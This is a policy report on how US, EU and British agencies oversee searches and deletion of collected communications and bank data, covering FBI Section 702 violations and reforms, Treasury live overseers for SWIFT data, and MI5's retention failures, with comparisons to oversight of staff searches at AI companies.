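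The FBI holds only a small part of what the government collects under Section 702. It receives a target's messages only if they are relevant to an open, full national security investigation, which was the case for about 3.67 percent of targets in 2024. But the FBI also investigates ordinary crimes and arrests people, so its searches can have more serious consequences for an American than an NSA analyst's. Between 1,500 and 2,500 FBI employees searched the data in the year to April 2025.

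### Applying the query standard

The query standard requires a foreign intelligence purpose, a specific factual basis and reasonable tailoring.

Suppose the FBI is investigating whether the Istanbul supplier buys missile parts, and bank records show that a week before a suspicious shipment, he paid the accountant in Ohio $40,000. An agent could properly search for her work email address, limited to the supplier's case file and the month of the payment. The purpose is to learn about weapons proliferation, the payment is the factual basis, and the limits keep out unrelated messages. The agent doesn't need probable cause, or even a suspicion that the accountant did anything wrong, and she might be a victim whose identity the supplier is using.

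Suppose the agent has a list of 300 Americans who attended a trade fair where the supplier gave a talk, and searches for all of them to see whether anything incriminating comes up. The purpose may still be foreign intelligence, but the agent has no facts about any particular person on the list. The search breaks the rule even if it exposes one of the supplier's partners, because the standard depends on what the agent knew before searching.

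Trivial mistakes can also violate the standard. If an agent has good reason to search for "Johnson" but types "Jonson", the search is a violation because the agent has no facts about anyone called Jonson.

### Violations from 2016 to 2021

The Justice Department's National Security Division audits the FBI's searches and reports violations to the FISA Court. It found no significant problems in the first several years of Section 702, but around 2016 it began to see more improper searches. Agents were often vetting groups of people for damaging information, as in the trade fair example. The FBI's software made this easy with "batch jobs", which ran many search terms at once under a single justification, so one bad decision could produce thousands of improper searches.

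In October 2018 the FISA Court ruled that the FBI's procedures, as agents applied them, violated FISA and the Fourth Amendment. The judge found that the FBI and the Justice Department had different understandings of when a search was "reasonably likely" to find what the agent wanted. Unlike staff at the NSA, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center, FBI agents did not have to write down why they were searching for information about an American, so auditors had little to check.

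Outside lawyers appointed by the court proposed that agents write down a reason before they could see search results. The government resisted at first. According to Lawfare, a national security law website, the government offered to have FBI lawyers approve access to the results of some batch searches. It did not agree to document individual searches, and instead described the burden this would place on the FBI's operations.

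The FBI began requiring agents to give reasons for their searches in 2019, but it let them choose the reasons from a drop-down menu. The court later questioned whether a stock phrase could count as a written statement of facts.

The violations continued in 2020 and 2021. FBI staff searched for people arrested in connection with the protests of summer 2020, suspects in the January 6 attack on the Capitol, members of Congress, and more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The rules then allowed searches for evidence of a crime as well as foreign intelligence, but in each case staff lacked specific facts to suggest that they would find either. An agent's suspicion that foreign money had reached the campaign, for example, would not have given the FBI specific facts about each donor.

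FBI staff also mislabeled more than 60,000 searches in 2021. In over 90 percent of these, they failed to label the search term as a US person's identifier, so the search could bypass the extra rules that protect Americans. In September 2021 the court called the FBI's problems "substantial and persistent" and its reading of the query standard "unreasonably lenient".

By April 2022 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court had noted a steep drop in searches, and a year later it saw signs that agents were applying the standard better. But it warned that auditors had examined only a fraction of the searches and could have missed serious violations. The court reported that the share of reviewed searches that failed the standard rose from about 1.8 percent in its April 2023 opinion to 4.2 percent in April 2024, then fell to 0.9 percent in March 2025. The 2025 figure includes one FBI division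 where 46 of 396 searches failed, or 11.6 percent.

### Which reforms worked

The FBI made so many changes in a few years that the Inspector General did not try to measure the effect of each one. For some of the changes, the timing is still good evidence of their effect.

Leaving Section 702 data out of searches by default probably had the largest effect on the number of searches. The FBI had originally included the data automatically so that agents would not miss a threat. In June and August 2021, it changed its two main search systems so that users had to choose to include it. The number of US-person searches fell sharply over the next three months, and the FISA Court saw no apparent explanation other than this change. The change also eliminated most of the violations by people who had not realized they were searching Section 702 data. To address the concern about missed threats, the FBI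 developed a reminder for users who left the data out.

In the fall of 2021, the FBI began requiring agents to write the reasons for their searches in their own words, which made the reasons more useful. Some agents found ways to read the results without entering a reason, so in September 2023 the FBI made agents enter one before the search would run. One employee had labeled an American as a foreigner to avoid writing a reason. The share of reviewed searches that failed the query standard fell from about 9.4 percent in 2021 to 3.1 percent in 2022, and then to less than 1 percent in the year after April 2024. Other reforms were under way at the same time, so the drop can't be attributed to written reasons alone. Written reasons also help auditors, who often ask agents about searches they ran weeks or months earlier.

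The evidence is clearest for limits on batch searches. Auditors traced tens of thousands of improper searches to batch jobs between 2019 and 2021. From June 2021 an FBI lawyer had to approve any batch of 100 or more searches, and from September 2023 every batch. Since then, auditors have found that only two searches in batches failed the query standard. Agents also run far fewer batches, down from 51 in the spring of 2022 to 5 in the spring of 2025.

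The Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act (RISAA) of April 2024 wrote many of these policies into law, so the FBI could no longer drop them on its own. It also introduced prior approval for ordinary US-person searches. Although the law lets supervisors give that approval, as of October 2025 the FBI allowed only lawyers to do so. Most violations of the query standard since then happened when an agent incorrectly ran a proper search that a lawyer had approved. An AI company could avoid this by having its software run the exact search that the reviewer approved.

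The FBI's Deputy Director sometimes took weeks or months to decide whether to approve searches for politicians and journalists. Paul Abbate, who held the post until January 2025, refused a few requests, but the FBI could not say which ones because it kept no record of refusals. When the Inspector General recommended keeping one, the FBI replied that this would take more resources without further protecting privacy. The Inspector General answered that a spreadsheet would be enough. The Inspector General has the better argument, because without a record of refusals nobody outside the Deputy Director's office can tell whether the approval requirement is a real check.

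The Justice Department's lawyers carry out the audits RISAA requires by reviewing search logs they receive each week, but they have no independent access to the FBI's systems. The FBI's own audit office reviews the same searches. That office had more than a dozen vacancies and lost its senior leader in April 2025. As passed in 2024, RISAA set the department's audit duty to end by April 20, 2026. The Inspector General urged the department to keep reviewing every search after that date, and the FBI said it would continue to cooperate.

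Since 2023 the FBI has also disciplined employees who search carelessly. It can suspend an employee's access and require more training after a first negligent search, with tougher measures for repeat offenders. By November 2024 it had decided more than 800 cases, found negligence in six, and referred one employee for investigation of possible intentional or reckless misconduct. The system seems fairly lenient judging by those numbers, but some employees had started calling the penalties "FISA jail".

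### What the falling counts measure

The yearly figures come from ODNI. The years through 2024 run from December to November.

| Year | FBI search terms tied to US persons | Changes that affected the count |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 | Agents choose reasons from a menu |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | Large batches in one hacking investigation; data off by default from mid-year |
| 2022 | 119,383 | First full year with data off by default |
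| 2023 | 57,094 | Lawyers approve every batch from September |
| 2024 | 5,518 | RISAA takes effect in April |
| 2025 | 7,413 | First full year under RISAA |

FBI searches fell 86 percent from 2020 to 2022. The drop from 2021 to 2022 was larger, at 96 percent, because one investigation into foreign hackers had inflated the 2021 figure.

The figures count distinct search terms, not the number of Americans the FBI searched for or the number of searches it ran. An agent might use ten terms to look for one person, including a passport number and several email addresses. The FBI also removes duplicates, so a term that agents search fifty times counts once. The Justice Department keeps duplicates in its audits, which partly explains why it counted about 9,089 US-person searches in the year after RISAA passed. The totals also include American companies and people whom the rules presume to be Americans.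 ODNI sometimes revises earlier figures when audits or new legal analysis change the count.

Some FBI and Justice Department officials worried that paperwork, constant audits and fear of discipline had made agents so cautious that they might miss a serious threat. Their evidence was mainly anecdotal, and none of the agents and analysts whom the Inspector General interviewed admitted to being personally reluctant to search. Nobody had studied why the number of searches fell. Since June 2023, one midsize field office has required written reasons and a lawyer's approval for all its Section 702 searches, including those for foreigners. Its lawyers did not find the work unreasonable, and its agents liked having a record of the approval.

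The ban on searching Section 702 data only for evidence of a crime has an exception for litigation. In a criminal case, for instance, prosecutors may have to search government files for material that the defendant is entitled to see. ODNI counted 113 US-person searches under this exception in 2024 and 1,081 in 2025. FBI staff opened the results of 245 of the 2025 searches.

ODNI says that these numbers depend on current litigation, which can vary widely from year to year. The 2024 figure may also be too low a baseline. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court received reports of 471 such searches between RISAA's passage in April 2024 and mid-March 2025. Either most of them took place in a few winter months, or the court and ODNI count repeated searches differently. These searches can help a defendant get a fair trial, but they also lead more people to search private messages that the government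 collected for another purpose.

### The 98.6 percent compliance rate

The Inspector General reported in October 2025 that 98.6 percent of the FBI's labeled US-person searches followed the rules in the year after RISAA passed. Justice Department auditors had found 127 violations among the roughly 9,089 searches.

In 68 of these violations, the search failed the query standard itself. Agents mistyped the search term in 37 cases and broadened the search or failed to limit it properly in 13. In the other 18, they did not have enough facts to justify the search. Most of the remaining violations involved agents who had not obtained a lawyer's approval, and nearly half of those happened in the first two months of the new requirement. This is a big improvement on the searches for protesters and donors.

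The Inspector General did not check individual searches and relied on the Justice Department's legal judgments. The review covered only one year, so the Inspector General would not conclude that the FBI's problems were over. Later court rulings could also turn searches that had counted as proper into violations.

The rate also depends on agents labeling their searches correctly. In a separate review of 10,667 searches that agents had labeled as not involving Americans, auditors found 64 that did. The Justice Department's check would not have included these 64, because it covers only the searches that agents label as US-person searches. Auditors catch such mistakes by sampling, and they don't sample every office every year.

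An agent who follows all the search rules can still find messages that should have been deleted. A coding error in a November 2020 software update stopped the FBI from automatically deleting certain emails and chats. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reported that the FBI had kept more than 72 million items too long, including material collected under other parts of FISA. Staff had opened 130,514 of them after their deletion dates and shared information from them 193 times.

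### Searches that nobody counted

In August 2024, Justice Department lawyers learned of a feature in the FBI's main search system called the "participants filter". An agent who opened the Istanbul supplier's messages could see a list of everyone who had communicated with him. If the agent selected the accountant's address, the system showed only the messages that involved her.

The FBI had not treated selecting a participant in the filter as a query, so the system kept no record of each use, did not ask for a written reason and did not require a lawyer's approval. According to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's March 2025 opinion, the Justice Department concluded that selecting a participant ran a new search of the raw data, using that person's account as the search term, rather than just sorting results the agent already had. The FBI turned off the filter in early 2025 and later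 restored it with the usual prompts and records.

The Justice Department thought that most of these searches would probably have met the query standard, because each one was narrower than the search that had produced the list. This argument has some merit, since an agent who may read all the supplier's mail sees less of other people's correspondence by looking only at the accountant's. But the filter also let agents single out an American without a good reason, which rules on US-person searches exist to prevent.

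Nobody knows how many Americans the agents singled out this way, but even a modest number would greatly lower the official compliance rate. If agents used the filter on Americans 1,000 times without the required approval during the year the Inspector General studied, adding these searches to the 9,089 would reduce the rate from 98.6 percent to about 89 percent. Adding 5,000 would reduce it to about 64 percent. Most of the added violations might be missing paperwork rather than unjustified searches, but auditors can't tell without records.

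The problem extended beyond one feature. On March 17, 2026, a FISA Court judge renewed Section 702 collection for a year but objected to other filtering tools, according to a *New York Times* report quoted in The American Prospect (2026). Nextgov's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026) reports the judge's reasoning that when an analyst narrows the results of a search on a foreigner to an American's messages, the search becomes a US-person query and must meet the stricter rules. The agencies therefore had to rebuild their tools.

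Because the ruling was still classified, the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute that campaigns for tighter limits on Section 702, relied on press reports for details. According to those reports, the FBI had been using a second filter, apparently with the Justice Department's approval, and the NSA and the CIA had similar tools. The center argued that the FBI's improved compliance rate "cannot be taken at face value". The campaign group Demand Progress complained that almost no members of Congress had access to the ruling while deciding whether to renew the law. The Justice Department appealed in April, according to an entry in GDELT Cloud's database of news events, *DOJ appeals court ruling limiting federal use of spy tool* (2026).

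The published counts for 2024 and 2025 are therefore best read as minimums. The large fall since 2021 is probably real, because batch jobs and accidental searches had been the biggest source of searches, and the FBI dealt with both. But the figures can't show how much agents switched to filters after ordinary searches began to require them to fill out a form and involve a lawyer. An AI company could create a similar gap by logging every name its staff typed into a search box but not their clicks from a flagged account to one person's chats.

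### The warrant dispute

RISAA left the decision to search with the FBI, but one federal judge has ruled that the Fourth Amendment requires a warrant to search Section 702 data for a US person, even when the government collected the messages lawfully (Congressional Research Service, *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement*). The defendant, Agron Hasbajrami, was convicted in a terrorism case before the Justice Department revealed that some of the evidence against him had come from Section 702 collection. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian research group, attributes the ruling to Judge LaShann DeArcy Hall and dates it December 2, 2024.

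Hall reasoned that inadvertently acquiring an American's messages "does not automatically permit the government to search" them without a warrant, according to The Blaze. But Hall refused on separate grounds to exclude the evidence, so Hasbajrami remained in prison. A district court's ruling does not bind the FISA Court, which three months later approved search procedures that did not require a warrant.

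The government argues that it already holds the messages lawfully and that searching them is useful. ODNI says these searches can identify victims of foreign hackers and clear innocent people, such as a traveler whose name and movements resemble a terrorist's. The FBI might lack probable cause for a warrant in either situation. A hacking victim could consent to a search, but the FBI may not know who the victims are until it searches.

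The government also says that more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information collected under Section 702 (Michigan Public, 2026). This is a good reason to keep collecting foreigners' messages, but the figure does not show how much of the law's value comes from searching for Americans, or how much would be lost if those searches required a warrant.

Critics can point out that the FBI failed to apply its own standard for years and fixed its worst problems only after the FISA Court and the Justice Department intervened. The low number of searches also makes a warrant requirement easier to manage than it would have been in 2021. Many searches return nothing, so Congress could require a warrant only when an agent wants to read the results. But delay remains a serious objection, given how long some requests to the Deputy Director took.

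Congress has already tried a narrow warrant requirement. From 2018 the FBI needed a FISA Court order before reading the results of certain searches made only to find evidence of a crime. By September 2021 it had never asked for one, although the Justice Department had reported several violations of the requirement. The rule depended on agents admitting that they were looking only for evidence of a crime. Requiring a warrant for every US-person search would avoid that problem, but an agent could still bypass the requirement by mislabeling a search term or using a filter that isn't recorded.

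### Collection after the law lapsed

RISAA had extended Section 702 only until April 2026. Congress postponed the deadline to June, but the House voted down a further extension on June 11. EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026) noted that the law had never lapsed. Section 702 expired at the end of June 12.

Collection continued after the law expired because the FISA Court's March approval lasts until March 2027. Some opponents of reform had suggested that companies might then stop handing over messages. The Brennan Center for Justice answered that companies still had to obey valid orders or face fines of at least $250,000 a day, and that the law still protected them from liability if they complied. The court-approved search procedures, which include most of RISAA's rules for the FBI, should also remain in force as long as the certification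 lasts.

In November the Director of National Intelligence, the Attorney General and the CIA Director asked Congress to restore the law. Two senior Democrats, Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner, wanted to do so before the newly elected Congress took office, but privacy advocates opposed this (Sledge 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). Supporters hoped to attach the renewal to the annual defense bill. In *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, Baratta (2026) argued that this would bypass an incoming Democratic majority that would probably reform the program.

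As of November 18, Congress had not decided whether to use the defense bill, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). In early December, the government was still collecting messages under a law that had expired nearly six months earlier, and the FBI still did not need a warrant to search them for information about Americans. If Congress does not restore the law by March 2027, the FISA Court will lack the authority to renew the certification.

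## Overseers who can stop searches of bank data

The Justice Department audits the FBI's searches after agents have had a chance to read the results. The US Treasury searches international bank transfers under stricter supervision. Outside overseers can watch the searches as analysts make them and stop any that break the rules.

The Treasury set up the Terrorist Finance Tracking Program shortly after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Under the program, the Treasury orders SWIFT, a Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks, to hand over messages rather than intercepting them itself. The messages contain names, addresses, account numbers, and the date and amount of each payment.

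Until the end of 2009, SWIFT kept all the relevant messages on two identical servers, one in the United States and one in Europe. In January 2010 it split its system into two zones, and the Treasury needed an agreement with the EU to keep the program going. The European Parliament rejected the first version and approved a revised one that July. The Treasury's need for European data probably explains why the agreement's safeguards are stricter than those Congress wrote for Section 702.

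The agreement requires regular joint reviews by an American team and a European one that includes experts from data protection authorities. The sixth review, the European Commission's *Joint Review Report of the implementation of the Agreement* (2022), covers December 2018 through November 2021. The two sides planned another for early 2024, but the Commission does not appear to have published it.

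### Europol's check on the bulk data

About once a month, the Treasury asks SWIFT for four weeks of certain types of messages from certain regions. The Treasury must make the request as narrow as possible and send a copy to Europol, the EU's police agency. Europol's data protection officer advises on each request. If Europol confirms that the request meets the agreement's terms, SWIFT must hand over the data. Europol never sees the bank messages themselves.

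Europol checked 33 requests in the three years. They averaged 136 pages, and Europol took about two days to check each one. It has not rejected any since the agreement took effect in 2010.

The Treasury itself does most of the narrowing of its requests, by studying which messages have produced useful leads. It takes 17 percent of SWIFT's message types and no data from the single euro payments area. Its evaluation for 2019 and 2020 recommended dropping three countries or territories and two message types, but also adding three places because of violent extremists with racial or ethnic motives. When the Treasury drops a region or message type from its requests, it also deletes the older messages of that kind, except those a search has already extracted. This is a good rule for any large store of data, because old records usually remain after collection stops.

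### From a suspicion to a result

Suppose an intelligence report indicates that the Istanbul supplier has been sending money to a terrorist group, and a Treasury analyst wants to see his transfers from the past six months. The analyst must already have information that gives "a reason to believe" the supplier has a link to terrorism or its financing, and must type in what that link is before the software will run the search. The system records the analyst's name, the time, the search terms and the reason.

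An overseer can see all this as it happens. SWIFT appoints three or four of the overseers (the Commission and the Treasury give different numbers), and the European Commission appoints one more. They hold US security clearances and work on the Treasury's premises. An overseer who has doubts can ask for more evidence or a narrower search, and the analyst gets no results until the overseer is satisfied. The software also stops any search that could return more than 10,000 leads, which guards against mistakes such as typing "or" instead of "and".

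The overseers check most searches live and the rest within one working day. If they object to a search that has already run, the Treasury may not use or share the results until the overseers are satisfied, so an urgent search can go ahead without the weeks of waiting that some FBI requests involved.

The supplier's results might include a $40,000 payment to the accountant in Ohio. The Treasury's analyst needs a separate reason to search for each person, and one payment from a suspect is weak evidence that the accountant has anything to do with terrorism. An overseer would probably stop a search for her transfers. Under the NSA's phone program, approval of the supplier's number would have let an analyst go on to the accountant, her sister and the dentist.

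If the results are useful, a manager can approve sharing them with police or counterterrorism agencies. Recipients may use them only against terrorism and only as leads, so a prosecutor who wants to prove the payment in court must get the bank's records another way. These limits are much tighter than FISA's crime exception and leave little room for use of the data to spread beyond terrorism.

The agreement also bans data mining, automated profiling and computer filtering. For example, the Treasury could not have software look for everyone who sends small sums to towns near the Syrian border. It keeps the data on a standalone system with no connection to any other database. The ban on data mining protects people nobody suspects, but it also limits the program to finding unknown terrorists by following money to or from a known suspect. An AI company under the same ban could investigate an account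 someone had reported but could not scan its logs for misuse that nobody had noticed.

### Few searches blocked

Analysts ran 29,807 searches in the three years, an average of 828 a month, down from 1,115 a month in the previous review period. The pandemic caused part of the fall because fewer staff could work in the secure rooms.

| December 2018 to November 2021 | Number | Share of all searches |
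|---|---|---|
| Searches that analysts ran | 29,807 | 100% |
| Searches that overseers questioned | 697 | 2.3% |
| Searches that overseers stopped live | 22 | 0.07% |
| Searches that overseers blocked in later review | 92 | 0.31% |

The overseers questioned most of the 697 searches as a routine check, not because anything looked wrong. About half of the 114 searches they stopped or blocked had overly broad terms or typing mistakes, such as two swapped digits in a bank account number. In the other half, the person being searched for had too weak a link to terrorism.

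Four out of five blocks came in the later review, when an analyst could already have read the results, even though the overseers checked most searches live. They may prefer to let a doubtful search run and study it afterward, or a quick live look may not be enough to spot a weak link to terrorism. Either way, the overseers' control depended less on the power to stop a search midway than on the rule that nobody may use the results until the review is finished.

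A low rate of blocked searches is hard to interpret. Analysts who know someone is watching may take more care, and the Treasury can suspend their access or send them for more training. But overseers who approve nearly everything may stop looking closely. With four overseers, each would have stopped a live search only about twice a year.

Europol and national authorities in the EU can also ask the Treasury to run searches, and overseers from SWIFT and the EU review every such request before anyone runs it. By the Treasury's count, 44 of the 508 requests in this period, or nearly 9 percent, did not show enough of a link to terrorism to go ahead without more information. European police presumably know the rules less well than the Treasury's own analysts, so some of the gap between the two groups is to be expected. Still, the figures show that the overseers are willing to hold up requests.

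The number of searches also doesn't measure how many people each search affects. The Treasury answered 262 of the European requests with 47,845 leads, each a summary of one relevant transaction, for an average of 183 leads per answer. Under the agreement, the reviewers are supposed to consider how many messages analysts opened, but the Treasury gives them the number of searches instead. It argues that the number of searches is a more realistic measure because the same message can turn up in several searches and many searches find nothing.

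### The five-year limit

The Treasury must delete messages within five years of receiving them unless a search has extracted them. Software has done this automatically since January 2018, and auditors working for SWIFT monitor it.

In September 2020 the Treasury discovered that it still had raw data delivered in April 2015, about five months past the deadline for deleting it. Staff had accidentally saved the data while copying files to new storage, even though the auditors were watching. The Treasury had deleted the copy in the searchable database on schedule, so no analyst could have searched the leftover data. A week after the discovery, the auditors watched the Treasury delete the data and confirmed that no backups existed. The Treasury now sends them daily notices about the database that holds the raw deliveries. It handled the mistake well, but the case shows that auditors can watch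 data being copied and still miss an extra copy.

The rule for extracted messages is a bigger weakness. The Treasury may keep these for as long as a specific investigation or prosecution needs them, with no fixed limit, and it treats any message that an analyst opens as extracted. Analysts look at most of these messages for a few seconds and close them. The Treasury could therefore keep the message about the accountant's $40,000 payment past the five-year limit because an analyst opened it, even if the analyst found it irrelevant. The NSA's rule, by contrast, requires an analyst who finds her email irrelevant to destroy it.

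Over the three years, the Treasury had not identified any extracted data that it needed to delete, and the EU team received no assurance that the Treasury would ever delete messages that analysts had opened but not used. The Treasury was building a tool to unmark such messages so that the five-year limit would apply to them again. Even useful leads are hard to delete on time, because the Treasury may not know when a case is over, as European authorities rarely report back on what they did with the leads.

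### Objections and official replies

Europol's supervisors, a panel of national data protection authorities, inspected the first requests made under the agreement in 2010 and said the written justifications contained too little detail for Europol to check them properly. The Treasury's account partly supports this criticism, because those requests named only two terrorists, both leaders of Al-Qaeda. In response to comments from Europol, the Treasury later added more names and more information about current threats.

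The Commission is satisfied that Europol now fully does its job of checking the requests. In the three years the Commission reviewed, Europol asked for extra information only once, about whether the pandemic had changed the threat from Islamic State. Longer requests are not always easier to check, and after a 2019 inspection by the EU's data protection supervisor, Europol said that changes from one month's request to the next needed to be easier to see. Europol also has an interest in approving the requests, because it receives almost half of the leads from the program's searches. The Commission responds that a police agency has the knowledge to judge a terrorist threat, but it also insists that Europol keep this checking separate from its cooperation with the Americans.

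Critics also object that the Treasury takes far more data than it will ever need. The US Treasury Department (2019) replied that "most people's information" would never appear in the data its analysts see. That fairly describes the searches, but it does not address the objection to collection itself. Outsiders cannot judge the scale either, because the Treasury keeps the number of messages secret and the public knows only that the total rose slightly. The Treasury says that terrorists could use detailed figures to work out which message types and regions to avoid.

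Secrecy also limits what anyone can learn about the overseers. The Treasury cannot say how many of the 697 searches the EU's overseer questioned and how many SWIFT's did, so nobody can tell whether one is stricter than the other. The EU team had access to the search logs and checked 20 randomly chosen searches in detail. It found no violations, but the Treasury withheld some details because of ongoing investigations. The sample was also small enough that, if one search in ten had broken the rules, it would still have contained no violations about 12 percent of the time.

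The team's members signed nondisclosure agreements, and the Treasury checked their report for classified or sensitive material before publication. The European Commission says that secrecy did not hamper the review and that the report includes every issue the team identified. Europeans who suspect a wrongful search can ask through a national data protection authority whether the Treasury respected their rights. The Treasury will not reveal whether it holds their data. It received no such requests in the three years, so the reviewers could not judge how well the process works.

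The overseers can watch only the searches that go through the Treasury's system. Finextra's *EU to maintain bank data sharing deal with US government following assurances* reports that in 2013 the European Parliament voted in favor of suspending the agreement, amid allegations that American agents had a back door into SWIFT. The EU kept the agreement. In the 2022 review, the Commission describes an assurance that no US department or agency has taken SWIFT's messages from the EU outside the agreement. In its slightly narrower written answer, the Treasury denies that it has done so itself and adds that the United States complies with the agreement. The allegations were about the NSA.

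The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board also reviewed the program. Its chairman called the program "thoughtfully designed" in 2020, but the board recommended detailed written guidance for analysts and more privacy experts. *Suspension of US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board investigations* (Sorel, Pimpie and colleagues, 2025) cites a news report that President Trump had fired three of the board's members, which left it unable to open new investigations. The president cannot fire the overseers in the same way because SWIFT and the Commission appoint them, but they depend on the US government for their clearances.

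### How many searches people can review live

The Treasury's analysts run about 40 searches per working day, or roughly ten for each of the four overseers. If a check takes ten minutes, one overseer could handle about 40 a day, so the overseers have time to spare for difficult cases.

The same method would work for the FBI at its present volume. The FBI ran about 9,089 US-person searches in the year after RISAA passed, or about 36 per working day. In the year to November 2021, it used almost three million search terms and would have needed around 300 overseers. Live review became practical only after other rules had eliminated most of the searches.

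Whether overseers could monitor every search at an AI company depends on what counts as a search. A few overseers could watch employees look up individual users if employees ran dozens or hundreds of searches a day, though the company would have to pay for night shifts if its investigators worked around the clock. Checking every automated scan would be impractical, because software that scanned ten million chats a day would require 250,000 overseers. If the software flagged one chat in a thousand, 250 people could review the flags before an employee opened the chats, which would be expensive but possible.

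An AI company would also need someone outside the company to appoint the overseers. SWIFT supplies the data and the Treasury searches it, so SWIFT has some reason to protect its customers from the Treasury. An AI company searches its own logs, so overseers on its payroll would be checking their employer. Its large business customers or a regulator could choose the overseers instead, and some companies already let outside evaluators test their models.

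## Enforcing deletion at MI5, the Dutch services and Europol

The overseers at the US Treasury can question a search because they see it happen. Keeping a file past its deletion date involves no visible action, so overseers usually learn of it only by inspecting the agency or when the agency admits it. Overseers in Britain, the Netherlands and the EU have each found an agency keeping large amounts of data for too long. The results ranged from the destruction of most of the disputed data to a new law that let the agency keep much of it.

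### MI5's forgotten copies

MI5, Britain's domestic security service, must destroy every copy of an intercepted message once it no longer needs the message for an authorized purpose. The law sets no fixed time limit, but under an official code in force since January 2016, agencies should set maximum retention periods for messages they intercept in bulk, normally two years or less, and automate deletion as far as possible.

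Suppose MI5 intercepts the Istanbul supplier's mail under a warrant, and an analyst copies a month of it to a shared workspace to look for patterns. The accountant's email is now stored in two places. Software may delete the original on schedule, but the copy stays until someone remembers to delete it, and the analyst who made it may have changed jobs by then.

MI5 stored and analyzed such data on a computer system without properly knowing what was in it. The judges who later examined the system call it only the "technology environment" because the details are secret. MI5 cleared it for limited use in October 2010, before there were policies on how staff should use and manage it, according to *(1) Liberty, (2) Privacy International* (2023), a judgment by the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the court that hears complaints about British surveillance. A review in 2011 recommended compulsory training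 and a deletion policy. The *Compliance Improvement Review* (2019), an independent inquiry by Sir Martin Donnelly, found that the number of users then rose enormously and the controls did not keep up.

In 2013, the interception commissioner found some of MI5's retention periods too long and some of its deletion inadequate, but he thought it "totally impractical" for MI5 to change its systems significantly while it was planning new ones. An internal MI5 document from November 2014 described the risk that searches would miss material that MI5 had to disclose in court. It also recorded that MI5 had not applied its deletion policy to much of its data and was keeping a vast amount it did not need. Eight days later, an inspection by the commissioner found a good level of compliance.

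MI5 reported a related failure in October 2017. The *Annual Report 2018* of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) says that officers on one MI5 platform could search several sources at once and save the results, but that MI5 had no policy for reviewing or deleting what they saved. The Commissioner, a senior judge, had taken over supervising MI5 in 2017. An AI company could make the same mistake with chats its investigators export to a spreadsheet.

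### What MI5's leaders knew

In January 2016 a compliance team at MI5 found that data might be held in "ungoverned spaces" in the technology environment. Another internal paper compared much of the environment to the "wild west". By March 2017 staff were warning that MI5 could not give outsiders enough assurance that it was handling information legally. In October 2018 they told the executive board that MI5 was not handling information legally.

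In January 2019 the board decided to tell the commissioner, and MI5 briefed him on February 27. MI5 later accepted that it should have notified him in 2016, almost three years earlier.

MI5 had told the Home Office, the ministry responsible for it, about a compliance problem in December 2016, describing it as a "red" risk of breaking the law. In October 2018 it said that it no longer needed to brief the commissioner because the risk had moved from red to amber. The Home Office official in charge had understood the risk to be about possible future failures, and did not find out which legal duties MI5 might breach. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal criticized this way of thinking and quoted a Canadian judge who had found the same thinking at Canada's intelligence service. Once managers call an illegal activity a "high legal risk", they can weigh it against its benefits and decide to accept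 it.

Donnelly found no attempt to hide information. In his account, deletion never became a priority because MI5 was busy with terrorist attacks, hostile states and cyber threats, and checking old systems was slow and poorly funded. MI5 ran a large program to prepare for a new surveillance law, but the program focused on new duties. It did not check all the existing systems because the rules on handling data had not changed much, even though MI5 was already breaking one of them.

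Under the new law, judges working with the commissioner had to approve MI5's warrants, and a board paper from October 2018 warned that he might refuse more of them until MI5 fixed the problem. This power gave the commissioner leverage, but it also gave MI5 a reason to put off telling him about the problem. The Tribunal had no evidence that any officer set out to conceal anything, though it called the board's delay "a serious misjudgement".

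### Unlawful warrants and no order to delete

The commissioner, Sir Adrian Fulford, acted quickly once he knew, and his inspectors arrived on March 18, 2019. On April 5 he ruled that MI5 had been holding and handling data unlawfully. He put MI5 into what he called "special measures," under which judges would probably refuse its warrants unless it could show that it would handle new material lawfully. By October he was satisfied with MI5's arrangements, although it had only begun to delete the old data. IPCO later reported very substantial progress with the deletion but published no figure.

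Two campaign groups, Liberty and Privacy International, took MI5 and the Home Secretary to the Tribunal. In January 2023 it held that successive Home Secretaries had issued unlawful warrants from late 2014 until April 5, 2019. A Home Secretary may issue a warrant only if satisfactory safeguards are in place for the data, including for its eventual destruction. The Tribunal held that MI5 had a duty to disclose serious and long-standing failures when it applied for a warrant. It also held that the Home Secretary acted irrationally by not asking how bad the problem was after repeated reports of a compliance risk.

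The Tribunal declined to cancel the warrants or order MI5 to destroy what it had unlawfully kept. It reasoned that MI5 had been entitled to collect the data and had kept only a small proportion of it for too long. It also thought that destroying everything would harm national security, and that sorting through years of warrants to find the unlawful ones would be impractical. The judges saw no evidence that anyone had been harmed.

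These reasons are reasonable, but they favor an agency that keeps poor records. MI5's data was hard to sort partly because MI5 had failed to organize it, and people who don't know that MI5 has their messages can hardly produce evidence of harm. The public judgment gives no figure for the small proportion.

The campaign groups also argued that oversight had failed because it depended on MI5 to report itself. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal disagreed, citing the commissioner's vigorous response in 2019. But he responded once he knew of the problem, more than four years after the 2014 warning, and his response does not show that he would have found it without MI5's help. Privacy International's *Landmark ruling exposes years of rule breaking by MI5* (2023) concludes that "at its highest levels, MI5 disregarded the law", but the Tribunal blamed a widespread corporate failure and declined to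 single out individuals.

### MI5 since 2019

MI5 reported 203 errors in 2024, up from 143 in 2023, but the commissioner considered none of them systemic, according to IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025). More than half involved bulk personal datasets, and most of these were typing mistakes in the details that staff recorded when they examined the data. MI5 found them because it had begun auditing staff's justifications more strictly, so a rising error count can be a sign of better oversight.

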